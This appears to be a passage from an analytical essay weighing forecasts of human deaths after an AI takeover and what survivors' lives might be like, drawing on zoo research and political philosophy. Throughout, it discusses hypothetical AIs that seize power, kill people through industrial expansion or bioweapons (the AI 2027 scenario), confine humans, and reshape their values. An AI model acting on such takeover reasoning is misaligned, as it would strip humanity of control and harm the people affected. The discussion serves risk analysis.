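The commenter on the Redwood Research notes who gave a 1% chance to an AI sparing people because of its own values also gave 1% to trade with humans who had kept control elsewhere and 5–10% to trade with aliens. Their total for all the motives was at most 10–15%. In the commenter's view, an AI could develop lasting concern for people only if its developers had almost succeeded in aligning it, and then it would probably not have taken over. Any concern for humans that did survive in a misaligned AI would nearly always produce something like crude simulated people who praise the AI all day. Trade with aliens would save people only if the aliens minded the loss of humanity in particular and would not accept a trillion happy beings elsewhere as a substitute.

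Suppose the chance that the AIs have any motive to keep humans alive is 12%, the chance that such a motive fails is 20%, and large motives are too rare to matter. The AIs then have no motive in 88% of cases. Greenblatt's allowance for AIs that do not want rapid expansion cuts this by about a tenth, leaving a 79% chance that industrial expansion kills everyone. Cases where a motive exists but fails add another 2 percentage points. With the other causes of death unchanged, this disagreement about motives alone raises expected deaths from about half of humanity to 88%.

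Greenblatt later became less optimistic. In a comment under the Redwood Research notes, he estimated a 35% chance that AIs care enough to give up a ten-billionth of their resources, and about a 75% chance that trade would give them sufficient reason, assuming that they care about acausal trade and that nobody offers more for some other outcome. If the two were independent, the chance that at least one holds would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or 84%, close to his original 85%. But if his conditions for trade held only two-thirds of the time, the combined figure would fall to about 68%. He also accepted that the two are correlated. He would expect less from both AIs and trading partners if humans turned out, on reflection, not to care about rescuing other humans.

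In the same comment, he raised the chance that industrial expansion kills most people to 35% and gave a 25% chance of something effectively like extinction. The 25% might cover all causes of death, but the table treats it as the figure for industrial expansion alone.

| | Greenblatt's 2025 notes | Greenblatt's later comment | Sceptical inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that expansion kills most or all people | 25% | 35% | 81% |
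| Chance that expansion kills everyone | 15% | 25% | 79% |
| Expected share killed by expansion | 30% | 39% | 83% |
| Expected share killed by an AI that wants to kill or alter people | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Expected share killed by the takeover | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Chance of extinction from any cause | 22% | 32% | 81% |
| Expected deaths from all causes | 51% | 57% | 88% |

Greenblatt's 85% covers only AIs that would actually give up a billionth or a trillionth of their resources, not those with what he calls a slight preference for keeping people alive. Readers who expect AIs to prefer living humans only when nothing better is available should therefore lower the 85%. Raising the 20% as well would count the same doubt twice.

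One commenter expected even a fairly kind AI to upload people who had not agreed to it, since they might come to agree later. Greenblatt said that counting every upload without informed consent as a death would not change his numbers much, because he expects an AI that cares about people to respect their refusal.

### Other forecasts

Christiano's 2023 figure of about 50% is the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths, while Greenblatt's similar figure is the expected share of people who die. If two billion people died in half of all takeovers and nobody died in the others, expected deaths would be 12.5% of the population. If everyone died in half of them and just under two billion died in the rest, expected deaths would be over 60%.

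Greenblatt's earlier figures were also for different outcomes. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he gave a 50% chance that a takeover kills more than 99% of people and, if it does, a two-thirds chance that it kills everyone. That makes the chance of extinction after a takeover about 33%. When a reader asked why the 50% was so high, he replied that his estimate that day was closer to a third. He later edited the comment to give a 40% chance that more than half of people die and a 20% chance that more than 99% do. These changes are a good reason not to give much weight to a difference of ten percentage points.

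In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong, Levin gives a much higher estimate, expecting about 89% of people to die if AIs take over. Levin thinks intermediate death tolls are unlikely, and argues that people who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight desperately, so the AI would either lose or exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths down until they are overwhelmed, when deaths can rise very suddenly. Levin compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly work out how many galaxies it would lose by sparing people, since present AIs that defy humans often behave irrationally.

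This is a fair challenge to Greenblatt, because more than half of his expected deaths come from futures in which some people survive. But it does not by itself raise the expected death toll. If a takeover killed everyone half the time and nobody the other half, expected deaths would still be 50% of the population. The argument about resistance is also weaker if the AI gains effectively all power, which Greenblatt's definition of takeover requires, before its industry makes Earth uninhabitable.

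Levin's higher total seems to come from leaving out takeovers that kill almost nobody. Across all futures, with or without a takeover, Levin gives a 29% chance of extinction or a tiny surviving population, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. If half of the people die in the middle group, expected deaths are 29% + 4%, or 33%. Dividing that by the 37% in the first two groups gives Levin's 89%, but this is the expected share killed after a takeover only if none of the remaining 63% involves one. If 10 of those 63 points were takeovers that killed almost nobody, the figure would be 33/47, or 70%. If 25 points were, it would be 53%, close to Greenblatt's estimate. Levin and the sceptical commenter therefore reach similar totals through different reasoning.

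None of these figures measures how well survivors live. Levin groups a small population kept in zoo-like conditions with extinction, whereas Greenblatt counts its members as alive, and neither estimate depends on whether those conditions are good or bad.

### Decisions and public warnings

Greenblatt thinks the death toll should change few decisions because a takeover would be terrible even if most people survived it. Humans would lose power, and the AIs would probably make much worse use of the rest of the universe. The expected death toll is also very high on any of these estimates. In an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano put the risk of a takeover within the next year nearer to 10% than 1%. With a 10% risk and eight billion people, a 50% death rate means 400 million expected deaths and a 90% rate means 720 million. Either would justify a major effort at prevention.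 Levin also thinks the disagreement over the death toll should not change what most people do.

The cause of the deaths can still affect which precautions are worth taking. Greenblatt notes that some measures could save lives by stopping failed takeover attempts, even if an AI eventually took over. These measures would not save people who later died from industrial expansion.

Researcher Carl Shulman gave another reason for accuracy. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argued that telling people they will almost certainly be killed, without good grounds, would be "deceptive rhetoric". The prediction is convenient for Soares because it can win support from people who care less than he does about the distant future, so Shulman thought Soares should check it as carefully as an inconvenient one. Similarly, he said, climate campaigners should not say that missing the next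 emissions target will soon kill everyone.

Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. He said that every plausible future he could see for humanity involved something he would clearly count as death. He agreed that it would be wrong to say "humanity will die" if he meant that people would live on in the solar system with little technology, but he thought that outcome unlikely. He also saw no need to mention every exotic possibility, such as aliens reviving the dead, just as people who believe in an afterlife warn their friends about deadly dangers without adding that death may not be the end. This is a good defence of leaving out remote possibilities, but Greenblatt and Shulman do not think survival is remote.

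Soares's institute still uses strong language. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) wrote that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". On Greenblatt's 2025 numbers, extinction would not be the most likely result even if a takeover were certain. Vaguer words such as "doom" can mislead too. About 80% of the 21 respondents to *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, did not count humans losing power as doom, so calling any takeover "doom" may leave many listeners expecting everyone to die.

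Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called a 10% risk of human extinction "a not unreasonable estimate". That figure is easy to misread in the same way, because it combines the chance of a takeover with the chance that a takeover kills everyone. If takeover were the only route to extinction, Greenblatt's 25% would imply a 40% chance of takeover, and the sceptical inputs only about 12%.

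In November 2026, Christiano gave a series of public lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. Christiano also thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after a takeover, but his estimate was only for the takeover itself. Wells nevertheless gave the article the subheading "AI will probably kill most of us".

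Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes another line from the lectures, where Christiano said an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. This could be true even if most of them die of something else. A 50% chance of takeover and Greenblatt's 50% death rate would give each person a 25% chance of being killed by AI, which could be higher than their chance of dying from any other single cause.

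## People kept in a reserve

An AI that keeps people alive in their own bodies might build shelters on Earth or a habitat in space, or it might leave people where they are and guard the planet. Leaving Earth intact would probably delay the AI's other projects the longest. How well people live depends on how much the AI gives up, the rules it makes for them, and its reasons for keeping them.

### What the keeper decides

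Space would be the most visible limit. At the density of Paris, about 20,000 people per square kilometre, all eight billion people would fit into 400,000 square kilometres, slightly less than the area of California. Earth today has nearly two hectares of land per person, including deserts and ice. The AI could also keep people apart. In the If Anyone Builds It supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that separates people so that they cannot kill each other. Complete separation would also prevent marriage and friendship.

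Decisions about population size, children and medicine depend on each other. Suppose the population stays at eight billion and everyone lives for exactly *L* years. Then 8 billion / *L* babies are born each year, and people under 18 make up 18/*L* of the population. If *L* is 80, that means 100 million births a year, and children are 22.5% of the population. If medicine raises *L* to 1,000, there are only 8 million births a year, and children are 1.8%. Each couple could still have two children, but over a lifetime of a thousand years instead of eighty.

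If the AI prevented all deaths, it would have to forbid births or keep enlarging the reserve. Growth of 1% a year would multiply the population by about 21,000 in a thousand years. If the AI allowed no children and did nothing to lengthen lives, the reserve would be empty in about 120 years.

The AI would also have a reason to restrict people's technology, since they might build a rival and, as Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?*, they would try to get around any monitoring. One commenter doubted that humans could compete and thought a superintelligence should worry more about the successors it builds itself. Another replied that it could have both problems.

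Shulman thought an AI could use few resources to give each person several superintelligent guards, which could also run the habitat and control its machinery. If each guard's mind ran on 20 watts, five guards would use about as much power as the body of the person they watched. Robot bodies would use more, but the total would still be tiny for an AI with the energy of a star. The risk that people would build a rival is therefore a weak reason to kill them if the AI wants them alive, especially if they are confined to a place where it controls the supply of computer chips.

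A cruder precaution would be to destroy all advanced technology. The commenter who suggested this did not think eight billion people without it could build a superintelligence any time soon, but conceded that most people depend on global supply chains to survive. Guards would let people keep their hospitals and factories but would reduce their privacy. Shulman told Soares that a humanity with only a small share of the universe need not be stuck in the solar system or at a low level of technology, since an AI could prevent both with few of its resources.

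The AI would also decide what people could learn about the world outside the reserve. It might let them talk to people in other reserves, or to aliens, or it might never tell their children that a takeover had happened. Its rules could also outlast their purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that governs by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, however much people come to dislike them. An AI that had fixed the values of the 1720s might still be enforcing slavery today.

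### What the keeper wants

An AI might keep people in a reserve because it wants humans to exist, to get what they want, or not to suffer. These motives can lead to very different treatment, even in reserves that look alike from the outside.

| What happens in the reserve | The AI wants people to exist | The AI wants people to get what they want | The AI wants people not to suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
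| Someone has a painful but harmless disease | Ignores it | Offers treatment | Treats it, perhaps without asking |
| A man beats his wife | Ignores it unless she might die | Has to weigh her wishes against his | Stops him |
| A couple wants a child | Agrees if it wants more people | Agrees if there is room | May refuse, since the child might suffer |
| Someone wants to leave | Refuses if leaving is dangerous | Agrees unless others object | Agrees unless leaving would cause suffering |

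An AI that only wants people to exist could neglect them badly without being cruel. Before modern medicine, nearly half of all children died before adulthood. If the same happened in a reserve, the population would hold steady with about four children per woman, just as it would with two if every child survived. An AI that only counted the living would see no difference between these reserves, and if medicine took any effort to provide, it would slightly prefer the one where half the children died. It would also be indifferent to wars, as long as births replaced the dead.

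An AI that wanted the specific people alive today to survive would treat them better, because it would have to cure cancer and prevent murder. But it could still ignore arthritis, depression and any torture that didn't kill, and Greenblatt's estimates would count the people who suffered these as survivors.

The AI that wants people to get what they want is closer to what *kindness* usually means. The essay *Being nicer than Clippy* describes niceness as a direct response to other people's preferences. On this view, a person's wish not to die is itself a reason not to kill them. This AI would treat pain because most people in pain ask for help. It would still need a way to settle conflicts between people and handle wishes that harm the person who makes them.

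An AI that wanted people not to suffer would relieve the pain even of those who could not ask for help, such as a baby or a prisoner whose jailers kept him silent. But unless it also wanted people to live, it could get everything it wanted by killing them painlessly or preventing births, since an empty reserve contains no suffering. Even if it did want them to live, it might forbid risky pursuits that people value, such as mountaineering, or alter people so that nothing upset them.

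### Kindness as leaving people alone

Vladimir Nesov, who took part in the debate between Christiano and Soares, suggested strict non-intervention as a different starting point for pseudokindness. The AI would treat people and their surroundings as a closed system, give that system some computing power, and let it run indefinitely. This applies most directly to uploads, but an AI could do much the same with a sealed habitat.

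A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* raises the same idea, and thinks AIs trained on human culture might come to respect the boundaries of any creature that matters morally. Such an AI would not want to create humans, and would treat intelligent octopuses just as well, but it would respect the boundaries of whoever already existed. This gives it a reason to leave people alone without any special liking for them, so respect may be a more likely motive than affection.

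An advantage of leaving people alone, rather than trying to satisfy their preferences, is that the AI cannot turn them into something they would hate to be. An AI that is always looking for ways to give people more of what they want will keep finding reasons to interfere, and may end up manipulating them.

But leaving people alone also leaves their suffering in place. If nobody in the reserve could cure a child's leukaemia, the child would die, although the AI could easily have cured it. A tyrant would stay in power until his subjects could remove him. Nesov recognised that a closed system can harm itself, as humanity may be doing by building AI, and treated strict non-intervention only as a first approximation. A fuller version would allow some outside influences, such as acceptable offers that people could take or refuse. An AI that offered a cure for leukaemia would save only the children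 whose parents and rulers accepted it.

How well people live also depends heavily on whether the AI draws a boundary around each person or only around the whole reserve. If each person has a boundary, a man who beats his wife crosses hers, and the AI has a reason to stop him. With only a boundary around the reserve, the AI would treat the beating as an internal matter. That is harder to defend if the AI already stops people in the reserve from building computers, to guard against a rival AI, because it is then choosing which acts to ignore.

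### What captivity does to animals

Zoos offer some evidence of what happens when a more powerful species takes over the care of another. *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits* (Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues, 2016) compared zoo and wild populations of 59 mammal species. Longevity, defined as the age by which 90% of the animals that reached their first birthday had died, was higher in zoos for 84% of species, including every carnivore. Short-lived species gained most, because zoos protect them from the predators and diseases that kill many of them in the wild. Long-lived species gained less, and some did slightly worse. But the researchers could use only generations that had died out, so their results for long-lived species mostly reflect older methods of care.

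Elephants were an exception to the general pattern. *Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants* (Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues, 2008) compared 786 females in European zoos with 1,089 African elephants in Kenya's Amboseli National Park and 2,905 Asian elephants working for a logging enterprise in Myanmar. African females born in zoos lived for a median of 16.9 years, compared with 56.0 in Amboseli, excluding deaths caused by humans. For Asian females born in captivity, the medians were 18.9 years in zoos and 41.7 in the logging camps. The researchers suspected stress, obesity or both as the cause.

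Zoos have since improved. The Zoological Society of London (ZSL, 2026) reports a study of more than 3,000 zoo elephants that compared 1960–1992 with 1992–2024. Life expectancy rose by up to 21% for females and 44% for males, and zoo elephants now survive at least as well as the wild and working elephants in the comparison. Species360, which holds the records, links these gains to changes such as softer floors, larger habitats and more attention to social groups (*ZIMS in Research*).

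The campaign group Born Free wants zoos to stop keeping elephants. In an article for the group, *Can an elephant ever really thrive in a zoo?*, Lewis objected that the figures for wild African elephants include those killed by people. Including these deaths lowers the median lifespan in the 2008 Amboseli data from 56.0 years to 35.9. Lewis also points out that infant survival is still lower in zoos for African females and for Asian elephants of both sexes, and that a third of elephants in British zoos show repetitive behaviour. Zoos have improved, but they look much better when the comparison includes wild elephants killed by people. Life in a reserve might likewise compare well with human life as it is now, with its wars and poverty, but badly with the life people could have had if they had kept control.

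Animals that live longer in captivity may also be less healthy. Cristofari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins*, found that male king penguins lived for a median of 20.7 years in zoos and 13.5 in the wild. They also examined chemical marks on the DNA of 64 males, which change as the birds age. By this measure, zoo penguins were 2.6 to 6.5 years older than wild ones of the same age. The researchers attribute this to plentiful food and little exercise, and compare it to the effects of a sedentary life on people. All 64 birds were still alive, so the study could not show whether faster ageing shortened their lives. *Global Data From Great Ape Zoo Populations Confirm a High Prevalence* describes a similar pattern in great apes, humans' closest relatives, which usually live longer in zoos than in the wild but are often overweight.

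Being moved into captivity can itself do harm. *Differences in age-specific mortality between wild-caught and captive-born Asian elephants* estimates that capture shortened the median lifespan by about three years in the best conditions and more than seven in worse ones. However, Clubb and colleagues found that in European zoos, Asian elephants born in the zoo died earlier as adults than those caught young in the wild. It is therefore hard to guess whether people an AI moved into a reserve would do worse than their children born there.

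Lifespan is a poor measure of how captivity feels, so researchers also look at behaviour. Many captive carnivores pace the same route over and over, which is a sign of poor welfare. Clubb and Mason (2003), in *Captivity effects on wide-ranging carnivores*, found that species that range widely in the wild paced more in captivity and lost more of their infants. According to the Associated Press (2003), they used more than 1,000 scientific articles covering 35 species and over 500 zoos. Polar bears did worst. Their enclosures were about a millionth the size of their natural range, they spent a quarter of their time pacing, and 65% of their infants died.

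Twenty years later, Bandeli, Mellor and colleagues (2023), in *The welfare problems of wide-ranging Carnivora reflect naturally itinerant lifestyles*, tested whether range size was the cause. They had pacing data on 456 animals from 27 species, and records of 13,518 births. Species with large ranges still paced more, but no longer lost more of their young. How much a species moves from place to place predicted both problems better. The researchers measured this by dividing the distance an animal travels in a day by a rough minimum for the distance it travels in a year. Coyotes score 0.86, because they cover most of their range every day. Giant pandas have small ranges but score only 0.04, because they stay in one part for a while and then move to another.

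This ratio accounted for 44% of the differences between species in time spent pacing, even without polar bears, an extreme case. That comparison included only 18 species, so the figure is uncertain. Bandeli and colleagues think roaming animals miss making decisions, meeting new things and solving problems, and that a larger enclosure alone would not help them much. Nobody has yet tested which of these matters most.

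### How far this applies to people

Humans live long and their ancestors roamed, so by analogy with other mammals they might gain few years from protection and suffer from confinement. But species differ too much for the analogy to give a figure for people. It fits people kept in shelters better than people kept on a guarded Earth, because a polar bear's zoo enclosure is a millionth the size of its range in the wild, whereas almost nobody alive has ever left Earth.

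The largest difference between people in a reserve and animals in a zoo is that people can say what they lack, though this would help only if the AI cared about the answer. Zookeepers have to infer an elephant's needs from its feet, hormones and pacing, and they took decades to learn that hard floors were hurting elephants. An AI could ask people on the first day, so it would have much less excuse than zoos for harm done out of ignorance.

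People would also understand more about their situation than zoo animals do. Most would know that they had lost control of their world, and could resent being fenced in even if they never reached the fence, though their children might mind less. Tidière and colleagues ask whether zoo animals experience their enclosures as a loss of freedom or as a safe place to live, and leave the question open. The zoo evidence does show that a keeper can lengthen lives without making them good. Every carnivore species that Tidière and colleagues studied lived longer in zoos, yet carnivores are especially prone to abnormal behaviour in captivity.

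### Judging a comfortable reserve

Suppose the AI treats humans well by most people's standards. It guards Earth, cures diseases, lets each couple have two children, and has robots do the unpleasant work. But it doesn't allow people to build advanced computers or leave the solar system, and they have no way to remove it.

A hedonist could consider life in such a reserve better than almost any life people have lived so far. To a hedonist, the loss of control would matter only if it made people unhappy. It might, since some would feel humiliated and others would fear that the AI would change its mind.

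For a desire theorist, how well people live in a reserve depends on what each of them wants. A woman who wants to raise a family and tend a garden gets what she wants, but an engineer who wants to send a ship to another star does not, however cheerful she is. Many people also want humanity to govern itself. If such desires count towards a person's own well-being, everyone who has them loses something, though the loss is smaller if only desires about one's own life count.

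On an objective list theory, the reserve provides friendship and health but limits autonomy, because people can choose a job or a spouse but not the rules they live under. It is less clear how much room the reserve leaves for achievement. A mathematician could still prove theorems, but the AI would already know them. This need not make the work worthless, since people still climb mountains that a helicopter could reach. But a scientist who wanted to cure malaria could not, because the AI would already have done it.

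Someone with a suffering-focused view would ask about the worst-off people, such as anyone tortured in a home the guards left private.

### Living under a kind master

Some philosophers think keeping people in a reserve would wrong them even if all their lives went well. Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree whenever someone else has unchecked power to interfere in their choices, even if that person never uses it. He calls this *domination*. The slave of a kind master may do as he likes, but only because the master lets him. In *Just Freedom* (2014), Pettit gives the example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband indulges her in almost everything but has the power to stop.

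Pettit thinks a democratic government can interfere in people's lives, for example by taxing them, without dominating them if they share control over what it does. People in a reserve would have no such control, because they could not vote the AI out, sue it, or appeal to anyone stronger. A kinder AI would make their lives more pleasant but would leave them just as dependent on its goodwill. Some people might still be less dominated than they are now if the AI protected them from a violent husband or a dictator.

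Matthew Kramer rejected this account of freedom in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003). He imagined a gentle giant, far stronger and cleverer than his neighbours, who could easily rule them but prefers to live alone in a cave. Kramer thought it absurd to call the neighbours unfree when the giant was so unlikely to interfere. On his view, people's freedom depends on how likely it is that someone will stop them from doing things.

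An AI that kept people in a reserve would be less like the giant, because it would post guards and would certainly stop anyone who tried to build a rival AI. Pettit and Kramer could therefore agree that people were unfree in that respect. They would still disagree about whether people were free to do the things that the AI could forbid but never would. The AI could narrow this disagreement by permanently rewriting its own code so that it could no longer interfere in most parts of people's lives, which would give up the power that Pettit objects to. If it could undo the change whenever it liked, people would still be living by its permission.

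## People granted wishes or remade

An AI that kept people in a reserve might also want to please them. In the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares give several examples of how this could go badly. They do not expect an AI to get as far as trying to please people, and they think one that did would probably do something stranger than anything on their list. But anyone who thinks an AI is likely to care slightly about people still has to say what it would do as a result, and the examples differ greatly in who gets hurt.

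### Giving people what they ask for

In the simplest example, the AI grants any wish that anyone makes, within a small budget of matter and energy. There are no safeguards, so humanity dies the first time someone wishes for it. Suppose each of eight billion people has the same small chance of making that wish in any given year. For humanity to have an even chance of lasting a century, each person's chance would have to be less than about one in a trillion per year. Real people would make the wish far more often than that, some in despair or rage, and others when drunk or as a joke.

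The AI could prevent this by separating people, so that nobody's wish could affect anyone else, and limiting the energy each wish could use. Yudkowsky and Soares think that all but the most cautious and thoughtful people would then ruin their own minds or lives. If someone made one wish a day, and one wish in a thousand did lasting damage, their chance of avoiding it would be 69% after a year and under 3% after ten. People who wish in a hurry, such as children, addicts and people in despair, would be most at risk. Letting people reverse their wishes would help only those who still wanted to, and a grieving man who had wished never to miss anyone again might see no reason to change back.

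In another example, people live together on a small habitable world and the AI satisfies all their apparent desires, including those for spite and revenge. The people whom others hate would suffer. Since they want to be left alone, the AI would have to rank some people's desires above others' or create new victims. The new victims would be harmed only if they could feel pain, but if one person in a thousand wanted such a victim, eight million of them would suffer. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people might have outgrown such desires or learned to handle them better. A father who wants his daughter's killer to burn for a thousand years might relent after ten, but the killer would already have suffered for that long.

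An AI that enforced the morals of the 2020s forever would hurt whoever those morals overlook. It would also have to choose whose morals to enforce, since some countries in the 2020s let same-sex couples marry and others could execute people for gay sex. People had barely begun to discuss what anyone owes to a copied mind, so uploaded minds might have no protection. Later generations might see these harms as terrible wrongs and be unable to correct them.

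It is harder to say who suffers when the AI lets people change but steers the changes towards its own tastes. Suppose it likes calm, agreeable people, and each year it offers a change that leaves 99% of a person's values as they were. If everyone accepts, they keep about 37% of their original values after a century and less than 1% after five centuries, and nobody has to be unhappy at any point. People's values also change a great deal in an ordinary life, so the problem must lie at least partly in the AI choosing the direction. C. S. Lewis feared something similar from human beings. He thought a generation that mastered human nature could decide the values of all later generations.

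The supplement also mentions uploads who become dictators, and an AI that counts nearly all animals as people and builds a paradise for nematode worms.

The essay *varieties of doom* describes a fictional case that is harder to judge, from the novella *Friendship Is Optimal*. A superintelligence called CelestAI, instructed to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies", uploads people, gives them the bodies of cartoon ponies, and creates a circle of friends for each one. These friends are full people who matter as much as the upload, but they exist only to suit that one pony. The novella is meant as horror, but according to the essay it mainly makes readers want to live in its world. People could therefore disagree about whether this future is as bad as death, depending on whether they would love or hate to become ponies.

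Iceman, the novella's pseudonymous author, later withdrew it as a picture of the future, arguing that language models learn human values from text and work nothing like CelestAI. The essay calls this retraction premature. A model that has read enough would certainly know that most people do not want to be ponies. Soares likewise thinks a superintelligence could work out what people would count as good treatment, and doubts only that it would want to treat them that way.

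### How other preferences distort a weak one

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument is that a weak preference is combined with other preferences. People who want to preserve nature also dislike pain, so with enough power they might remove its parasites and the mosquitoes that kill children, or at least make parasitic larvae numb their hosts. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably also want to change them.

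A preference for leaving people unaltered protects them only if it is stronger than every preference for altering them. Suppose an AI has 100 other preferences that bear on what people are like, and each has a 5% chance of being strong enough to cause a change. If these chances are independent, the chance that people stay as they are is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. This complicates Christiano's argument that a mind with messy, varied preferences is more likely to have a kind one, because the same variety gives it more reasons to interfere. But a preference about mathematics or distant stars would give the AI no reason to alter people, so the number of relevant preferences could be far below 100.

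Thane Ruthenis, who took part in the later debate on Christiano's and Soares's arguments, thinks a superintelligence would go further, picking out the features of people it liked and building something new that had those features and suited its other values better. Ruthenis compares this to someone who loves their country and can rewrite every detail of its culture. They would keep what they loved and change so much else that the country might become unrecognisable, even hateful to others who had loved it. People who love dogs might make them tidier and more obedient, and some people who care about animals would turn every predator into a vegetarian.

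Ruthenis notes, as an exception, that most people would not take their friends apart and rebuild them to be more pleasing, even if they could. Ruthenis attributes this to thousands of years of people complaining and pushing back against bad care, until others learned to care for them in ways they welcomed. On this view, a medieval person with a superintelligence's power would probably make their loved ones miserable. An AI's makers would have much less chance to correct it than people have had to correct each other.

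Developers correct AIs by training them on large numbers of human judgements, but this correction would stop after a takeover. One participant in the debate hoped that caring about others as friends might be simple enough for an AI to learn anyway. Another replied that human friendship is a complicated way of forming alliances, which includes judging how useful the other person is and can end in betrayal. An AI that copied all of this might lose interest in people once they had no power.

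### The creatures in AI 2027

The "race" ending of AI 2027 describes how an AI could like something human and still leave no humans alive. As part of a peace deal, the United States and China agree to replace their AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which those AIs design. It inherits distorted goals from both without people noticing. For a time, most diseases have cures, poverty is over, and nearly everyone has a luxurious income. In 2030, when people are in the way of its factories, Consensus-1 kills them with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for study or revival.

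By 2035, bioengineered creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves" live on Earth. They sit in something like offices all day, looking at reports of what the AI is doing and excitedly approving of it. The AI keeps them because this satisfies some of the drives of Agent-4, an earlier American system.

A drive for approval could come from training that rewards an AI when people approve of its work. Ordinary people are a poor way to satisfy it, since they also complain, sleep and want to do other things. If a person approved of half of what the AI did, and a designed creature approved of all of it while eating the same amount, the AI would get twice as much approval from the creature. The AI would keep real people only if it also wanted those particular people to live.

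A hedonist might think the creatures have good lives, if their excitement is pleasant. A desire theorist could compare them to people who take Parfit's drug, since the AI gave them a craving and then satisfied it. On an objective list theory, they have very little of what makes a life good, because they achieve nothing and do not choose how to live. They might also suffer from side effects of their design. For example, breeders gave corgis short legs that suited herding cattle, but the same trait makes slipped discs more common.

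The people who died gained nothing from this unless someone revives them. The example is therefore better evidence about human-like drives in general than about Christiano's version of kindness, which is concern for weak creatures that already exist. An AI with even a little of that concern would have had a reason to move people out of the way of its factories instead of killing them.

### Whether kindness survives reflection

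Habryka doubts that concern for existing creatures would last. He thinks an AI might share the human idea of kindness while it was about as capable as a person, but he expects that idea to stop making sense to the AI as it thought further and gained power. He compares the idea to the belief that a person needs one continuous stream of experience with a good past and a good future. That belief makes sense now but may not once people can copy themselves and edit their memories.

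An AI could be kind without favouring the people who happen to be alive. In 2023, Habryka wrote that he would probably end up giving the beings alive in 2022 no special consideration over others that could have existed. An AI that reached the same view might replace people with minds it preferred and consider this the kinder choice.

An AI might also become attached to an exaggerated version of a human. Some birds neglect their own eggs and try to sit on a giant artificial one because it exaggerates the features they respond to. Habryka speculates that for a language model, the exaggerated human might be a mind much better than any person at producing internet text. The AI would count such minds as human and care for them, though most people would not consider them human.

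Christiano called this way of thinking utilitarian. It is impartial between existing and possible people, and would not spare even a trillionth of an AI's resources for those who exist. Habryka objected that he meant an agent that would come to understand kindness differently, not one that gives up some kindness to get more of something else. He was also very unsure how his own idea of kindness would change, and took this as a sign that different minds would arrive at different ideas of it.

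A commenter answered that an AI unsure what kindness to humans meant could reason as people might about fish. People who want to be kind to fish might eventually decide that this means giving them pleasure, letting them live in natural surroundings, or not interfering with them. They don't need to settle which is right to see that some available actions are better than killing the fish by all three standards. This is a good answer as long as every standard is about the creatures that already exist, but it fails if the AI concludes that those creatures have no special claim, which is the possibility Habryka takes most seriously.

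Greenblatt said he might let copies of himself be switched off if a wiser version of him thought the resources had a better use. He would still want to keep alive anyone who did not want to die. He also thinks many agents will make promises and trades before they have finished reflecting, so values that would not have survived reflection could still have a lasting effect. An AI could protect its kindness by committing to it early, but that kindness would be immature, and the risk would be the same as in permanently adopting the morals of the 2020s.

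### Asking people first

Christiano replies to the whole list that kind people usually try something else when the creatures they want to help strongly dislike the proposed help. He imagines a weak species waiting for humans to arrive. One member thinks the humans might let them carry on with a trillionth of the universe's resources, since killing them would bring no benefit and humans seem to care a little. Another is sure the humans will transform their society in a way the species would find about as bad as murder. Christiano thinks the second prediction misjudges how people behave, because in practice respecting others usually includes respecting their independence.

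He allows one exception, which is that some utilitarians who had not thought things through might help people in a way that most people would consider as bad as being murdered. The exception may be large, because the AIs in Yudkowsky's thought experiments are like extreme utilitarians and fill the universe with whatever pattern they rate highest.

Christiano's claim against Soares is only that an AI that cared slightly about people would probably avoid helping them in ways as bad as death. He is not optimistic about AI in general. Patel reports that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. In the Toronto lectures that Wells describes, Christiano said that a takeover would end human sovereignty and self-determination even if people survived it.

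An AI that asked everyone affected, and stopped when they refused, would avoid most of the outcomes on the list.

| Outcome | Who would refuse, and when | Would asking prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone wishes for humanity to die | Almost everyone, beforehand | Yes |
| Someone makes a wish that ruins their own life | Perhaps the same person, afterwards | Only if the AI can undo it |
| The AI satisfies cruel desires | The victims, beforehand | Yes, unless it creates victims who cannot refuse |
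| The AI fixes the morals of the 2020s | Later generations | Yes, if it keeps asking |
| The AI steers how people change | Perhaps nobody | No |
| The AI replaces people with human-like creatures | Almost everyone, beforehand | Yes |

An AI that seized power would have done so against most people's wishes, but it could still listen to them about their own bodies and minds. Christiano's argument requires only that the AI stop when people refuse and it would give up almost nothing by stopping. Seizing power could gain the AI nearly everything it wants, whereas turning people into something they would hate might gain it very little. It would be less likely to listen if it strongly wanted to change them.

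### Extrapolated volition

Soares was more worried about people who would not refuse. He said people's preferences are not very consistent, so they could agree to each step in a series of changes and end up with a result they would have rejected at the start. He also thought it is easy to ruin people by giving them power before they are wise. Many teenagers, for example, hold foolish philosophies, and some might commit to one permanently if they could.

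His preferred standard is extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 as a goal for AI. An AI that followed it would act on what people would want if they were wiser and knew more. It would check the result of a series of changes against the considered judgement of the person at the start, so that person could reject the result.

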